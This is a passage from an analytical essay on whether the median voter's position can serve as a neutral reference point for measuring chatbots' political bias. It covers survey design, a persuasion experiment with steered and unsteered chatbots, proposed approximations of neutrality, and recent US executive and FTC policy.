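OpenAI took many of its topics from the platforms of the major US parties, so the two parties become the natural sides, and the test is less likely to include positions that both reject. Anthropic weighted all its pairs equally but suggests that an ideal test might weight topics by public opinion or by their importance in public debate. Either weighting would bring survey data into a test that otherwise doesn't need any.

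Tests that compare a chatbot's answers with the distribution of public opinion also favor the median if the chatbot always gives the same answer, because no other answer is closer to the public on average. In the immigration example, the best score such a chatbot can get is 0.6.

The decision about which views are fringe depends most directly on a headcount. The replication of the Washington Post's test required each party's side of a question to have at least 30% support within that party. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* suggests a more general rule that if an answer has room for k positions, any sufficiently like-minded group making up at least 1/k of the population is guaranteed representation. A group would need 20% of the population if k is 5, or 10% if k is 10.

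The choice of k can determine whether an answer includes a minority at all. An answer with two short paragraphs can present two positions, so only groups with at least half of the population are guaranteed a place. In the carbon tax example, the three voters who want no tax would have no such guarantee. They would have one if the answer could present four positions, because a group would then need only a quarter of the population.

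## Whether the median position deserves to be called neutral

Researchers can set the zero of a score at the median voter's position without treating that position as neutral. Calling it neutral is a stronger claim and needs its own argument.

### The case for the median

The median gives every voter the same weight. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, between two options, simple majority rule is the only method that counts all voters alike, favours neither option in advance and lets one changed vote break a tie. When positions lie on a line, the median voter's position wins a majority vote against any other position. The mean also gives voters equal weight, but a voter can pull it towards her own side by exaggerating her position, which doesn't work with the median.

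Outsiders can also check a median. The CES publishes its responses, so anyone who distrusts a score can recompute it with other questions or another electorate. OpenAI defines what counts as zero bias on its own test and grades the answers with its own model. A company that used the median voter could still pick flattering questions, but the public's answers would set the midpoint.

The median also has a place in democratic theory. On the usual account, an election gives the winning party a mandate to carry out its programme, but this fits poorly in the many countries where no party wins a majority. In their 2005 book *Elections, Parties, Democracy*, Michael McDonald and Ian Budge argued that elections instead confer a "median mandate". On their view, elections are meant to give the median voter's position control over policy, usually through the party in the middle of parliament. If a left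 party has 40% of the seats, a centre party 15% and a right party 45%, the centre party holds the middle seat, and neither of the others can outvote the rest without it.

The median mandate argument is about governments, which have to settle on one policy for everybody. The law can contain only one minimum wage, but a chatbot can explain the case for 10 dollars to one user and the case for 15 to another. The argument is a good reason to think that the median voter's view has a special claim to become law, but a much weaker reason for a chatbot to recommend that view.

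### The centre as a political position

The most common objection is that moderate views are a political position like any other. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* supports this objection with an argument from the philosophical literature that no policy is equally distant from everyone's preferences. On a line, no position can be equally far from more than two different ideal points. If three voters have ideal points at 20, 40 and 70, for example, the position 30 is 10 points from the first two and 40 from the third.

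The median balances the number of objections on each side, but not their strength. Among the five voters from the first section, two find a chatbot at 40 too right-wing and two find it too left-wing, but the two on the right are further from it. Calling the median "neutral" is therefore defensible if the word means that equally many people would move the chatbot each way, but not if it means that nobody has more to complain about than anybody else.

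The median voter often wants change, which weakens the related objection that a centrist standard protects existing policy. In the minimum wage example, the legal minimum was 10 dollars and the median voter wanted 12. In Barmettler's data, Swiss voters accepted 22 of 48 proposed changes. Avoiding a question can favour existing policy more than giving the median voter's answer does. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* gives the example of a user who asks what share of the budget should go to schools. A chatbot that replies only with the current share may seem to endorse it.

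The objection to calling the median neutral is stronger when it concerns the survey questions. Surveys mostly ask about proposals that politicians are already discussing, so a score can't reflect a chatbot's view on an idea that no party has taken up. People also get used to the laws they live under, so the median of their answers will partly reflect those laws.

### Facts, values and minorities

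Majorities can be wrong about facts. If facts are tested separately, as suggested earlier, the median is used only for questions of value, but many political preferences depend on factual beliefs.

Suppose, for example, that 40% of voters support the death penalty regardless of its effects, 35% oppose it regardless, and 25% support it only if it deters murder.

| What the last group believes | Support | Oppose | Median answer |
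|---|---|---|---|
| The death penalty deters murder | 65% | 35% | Support |
| The death penalty doesn't deter murder | 40% | 60% | Oppose |

The voters' values are identical in both rows, so the median answer to "Do you support the death penalty?" depends on what they believe about crime, even though the question seems to be about values. In 2012 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that existing studies couldn't establish whether the death penalty raises murder rates, lowers them or has no effect. If the 25% believe the death penalty deters murder, a chatbot that shares their values but accepts the committee's conclusion would not support it, and would score to the left of the median.

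An evaluator could separate the two parts by asking voters and chatbots conditional questions, such as "Would you support the death penalty if it had no effect on the murder rate?" In the example, the median answer is no, regardless of what people believe about deterrence. In practice, though, some respondents will ignore the condition and answer from their actual beliefs, and large surveys such as the CES mostly ask about policies directly. Restricting existing survey data to "questions of value" therefore removes only the most obviously factual questions.

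Without this separation, an evaluator may record accuracy as a political lean. According to a New Republic opinion piece (2026) sharply critical of the Trump administration, Chinasa Okolo of Brookings told NPR that some people consider basic scientific facts left-leaning. But as the death penalty example shows, a chatbot can have every fact right and still be far from the median voter because its answers reflect different values.

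Separating facts from values doesn't address hostility to a minority, because that hostility is a matter of values. Gallup found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people in 1958, 20% in 1968, a year after the Supreme Court struck down the remaining state bans, and 94% in 2021. A chatbot that defended such marriages in 1958 would have been far from the median voter, and moving it to the median would have made it worse.

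One reply is to copy constitutions, which protect some rights from ordinary majorities. The evaluator would leave out any item that asks whether a group should have basic rights. But the evaluator would then have to decide which rights are basic, and disputes over abortion and guns are partly about that. A better reply is that distance from the median isn't automatically a fault. A developer can report that its chatbot departs from the majority on an issue and explain why it should. This keeps the median as a reference point but gives up the claim that every chatbot ought to match it.

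### Many countries and no common electorate

People in many countries use the same chatbots, so the evaluator also has to choose whose median to use. Suppose the median voter is at 30 in one country and at 70 in another. A chatbot at 50 is 20 points to the right of the first and 20 points to the left of the second. Its average signed distance from the two medians is zero, although it is at neither.

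Pooling all voters doesn't help much, because the largest countries would dominate the result. If the second country has nine times as many voters as the first, the pooled median will be close to 70 and the smaller electorate will hardly affect it. Some governments also prevent free elections and honest polling, so there is no trustworthy median to include for their countries.

A chatbot could instead adapt to each user's country. Users on opposite sides of a border would then get different recommendations, and in a country where most people want to ban homosexuality, the chatbot would recommend a ban. The best reply to the objection is to keep the chatbot's answers the same in every country and publish a separate score for each one. That gives a reader in Sweden or the United States a usable number, but it means accepting that no chatbot can be at the median everywhere.

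### When chatbots move the median

If a chatbot changes its users' minds, it also changes the median that evaluators measure it against. Suppose everyone in the five-voter example uses a chatbot at 30, and their conversations move each of them a tenth of the way towards it. The median falls from 40 to 39, and the chatbot's signed distance shrinks from −10 to −9 without any change in its answers. After seven such rounds, the distance is −4.8. Evaluators can avoid this by using a median estimated before the chatbot's release, but they then also miss later changes in opinion that had nothing to do with chatbots.

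How serious the problem is depends on how much chatbots persuade people. Aldahoul and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 1,523 American participants. Each participant supported or opposed one proposal on each of four topics, which were gun control, immigration, police and taxes. Before most of these decisions, the participant discussed the proposal with a chatbot for three minutes. For each topic, the researchers randomly assigned one of the following:

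- a conservative-leaning or liberal-leaning model with no instructions beyond staying on topic and behaving naturally (unsteered)
- a conservative-leaning or liberal-leaning model with instructions to argue for its side (steered)
- a model with instructions to present both sides
- no conversation

The researchers had already measured the models' positions on each topic, and they used the most conservative and most liberal ones. They then checked whether participants ended up on the side where they had placed the model. In the table, an odds ratio of 1 means no effect.

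| Conversations | Movement towards the model's side | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | −0.2 percentage points | 0.98 (0.82 to 1.17) |
| Difference between steered and unsteered | +10.6 percentage points | 3.36 (2.46 to 4.61) |
| Steered and unsteered together | +3.5 percentage points | 1.48 (1.28 to 1.72) |

The study compares the combined effect of 3.5 points with that of professional campaign advertising, but all of that effect comes from the steered conversations. The researchers detected no effect in the unsteered ones, and the confidence interval excludes the smallest effect they had preregistered as meaningful.

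One explanation is that unsteered models seldom argue for the side they favour. Aldahoul and colleagues also took real political questions from ChatGPT users and put them to five other models. Three language models judged whether each answer was conservative, liberal or neutral. The judges rated between 64% and 80% of each model's answers neutral. All five models gave more liberal answers than conservative ones, by 7 percentage points for Grok 4.1 Fast and 24 for Mistral Large 3. The judges agreed only moderately, so these percentages are rough, but they suggest that a model can choose the left-wing option in a one-word survey and still say little in its favour when a user raises the subject.

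The experiment has limits as a test of everyday use. Participants came from an online panel and answered immediately after a single short conversation, which they may have forgotten by the next day. The analysis includes 391 conversations in which the participant never typed anything, which would dilute any effect. People who consult a chatbot for years might change more, and an effect too small for this experiment to detect could decide a close election. In the 2024 experiment that Stray cites, conversations with chatbots raised support for Biden, though it concerned a candidate rather than single policies.

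For now, the result weakens the objection that chatbots shift the median voter they are measured against, at least for unsteered chatbots. It also makes a measured lean a less important sign of political influence. Instructions can make a chatbot far more persuasive than its lean alone would, and a chatbot that scores zero in a survey can later receive such instructions. Evaluators worried about influence should therefore examine a chatbot's instructions and actual conversations as well as its distance from the median voter. The lean matters more directly when a user asks the chatbot to choose, for example between two ballot options.

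### Neutrality as a matter of degree

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher and colleagues) argues that no chatbot can be fully neutral, whether the standard is the political centre or anything else. Taking no position helps whichever side is already stronger, and even a commitment to neutrality promotes particular values, such as tolerance. Nobody could confirm full neutrality, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and the developers' intentions are hidden. Training is another obstacle, because models learn from text and ratings that people produce. And because a model's answers vary at random, it could be neutral on average but biased in a particular conversation.

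Fisher and colleagues adopt the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality comes in degrees, so developers can approximate it. They propose eight ways to do so and judge each on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user control.

| Approximation | What it involves | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declining to answer | Usefulness, user's control |
| Avoidance | Giving related information without answering | Clarity, user's control |
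| Reasonable pluralism | Presenting all reasonable views | Safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | Labelling the bias in an answer | Safety, fairness |
| Uniform neutrality | Giving every user the same answer | User's control |
| Reflective neutrality | Matching each user's own politics | Safety, fairness |
| System transparency | Describing the bias of the whole system | Safety, fairness |
| Neutrality through diversity | Having many chatbots with different leans | Safety, clarity |

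Some definitions of neutrality conflict. A chatbot can't give every user the same answer if it matches each user's politics or adapts to each country's median.

The median voter isn't on the list, and a chatbot that always recommended the median position would fail the paper's fairness test of treating all viewpoints impartially. But both kinds of transparency need a reference point, and the median voter could serve as one. So researchers can still measure bias against the median, although the argument that full neutrality is impossible counts against calling it neutral without qualification.

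### Who sets the reference point

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which tells US agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and that are "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order's one example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). This identifies a direction in which a model may not lean, but the order doesn't define the neutral position from which to measure a lean.

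The White House budget office, OMB, issued guidance in December 2025 under the title *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). It repeats the principle of neutrality but drops the mention of DEI. Agencies must request four things from vendors:

- the policy on acceptable use
- documentation of the model
- resources for users
- a way for users to report biased answers

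They may also request the vendor's own bias evaluations, and the guidance suggests testing with pairs of prompts on political topics. Anthropic's test of even-handedness uses such pairs, so the suggestion points towards equal treatment as the standard. But it is only an example, and the guidance doesn't name a reference point either.

A vendor can therefore choose the zero point as well as the test. In the worked example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 0.04 to the right of the median voter and 0.16 to the left of the midpoint between the parties. A vendor could submit either number with an accurate description of the method, so an agency comparing two vendors might be comparing scores measured from different zero points.

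The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, took another approach in July 2026. Its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) covers companies that sell chatbots to the public. It treats secretly steering a chatbot towards ideological goals as a possible deception of consumers, which companies may avoid by disclosing the steering. The FTC's announcement (2026) gives the standard as "reasonable consumer expectations for objectivity and accuracy".

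Consumers' expectations are a kind of reference, but they aren't a position on a political scale, and consumers disagree about what an objective answer would be. The New Republic reports that in 2025 Missouri's attorney general sent demand letters to four companies because their chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Trump's supporters and opponents would probably expect different rankings. If the FTC surveyed consumers about their expectations, it would be measuring public opinion and would have to decide how to combine the answers.

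The proposal also doesn't define where routine safety training ends and ideological steering begins, as the marketing news site PPC Land (2026) notes. Rozen and Godoy (2026) report in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* that even training a chatbot to avoid discriminatory answers could break the law. In a joint comment with two other groups, the digital rights organisation EFF (2026) objects that every model reflects its developers' choices, so there is no unaltered version to return to. This is a strong objection to treating a model's answers before steering as neutral. A median doesn't have this problem because it comes from voters' answers instead of an earlier version of the model.

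The New Republic argues that because the terms are so vague, the administration in power decides what counts as ideological. Using the median voter as the standard would limit that discretion but not remove it, since officials could still choose the electorate and the questions, and either choice can change the result. A safer rule would require vendors to publish their models' answers to a complete public survey, such as the CES, so that outsiders could calculate the scores.
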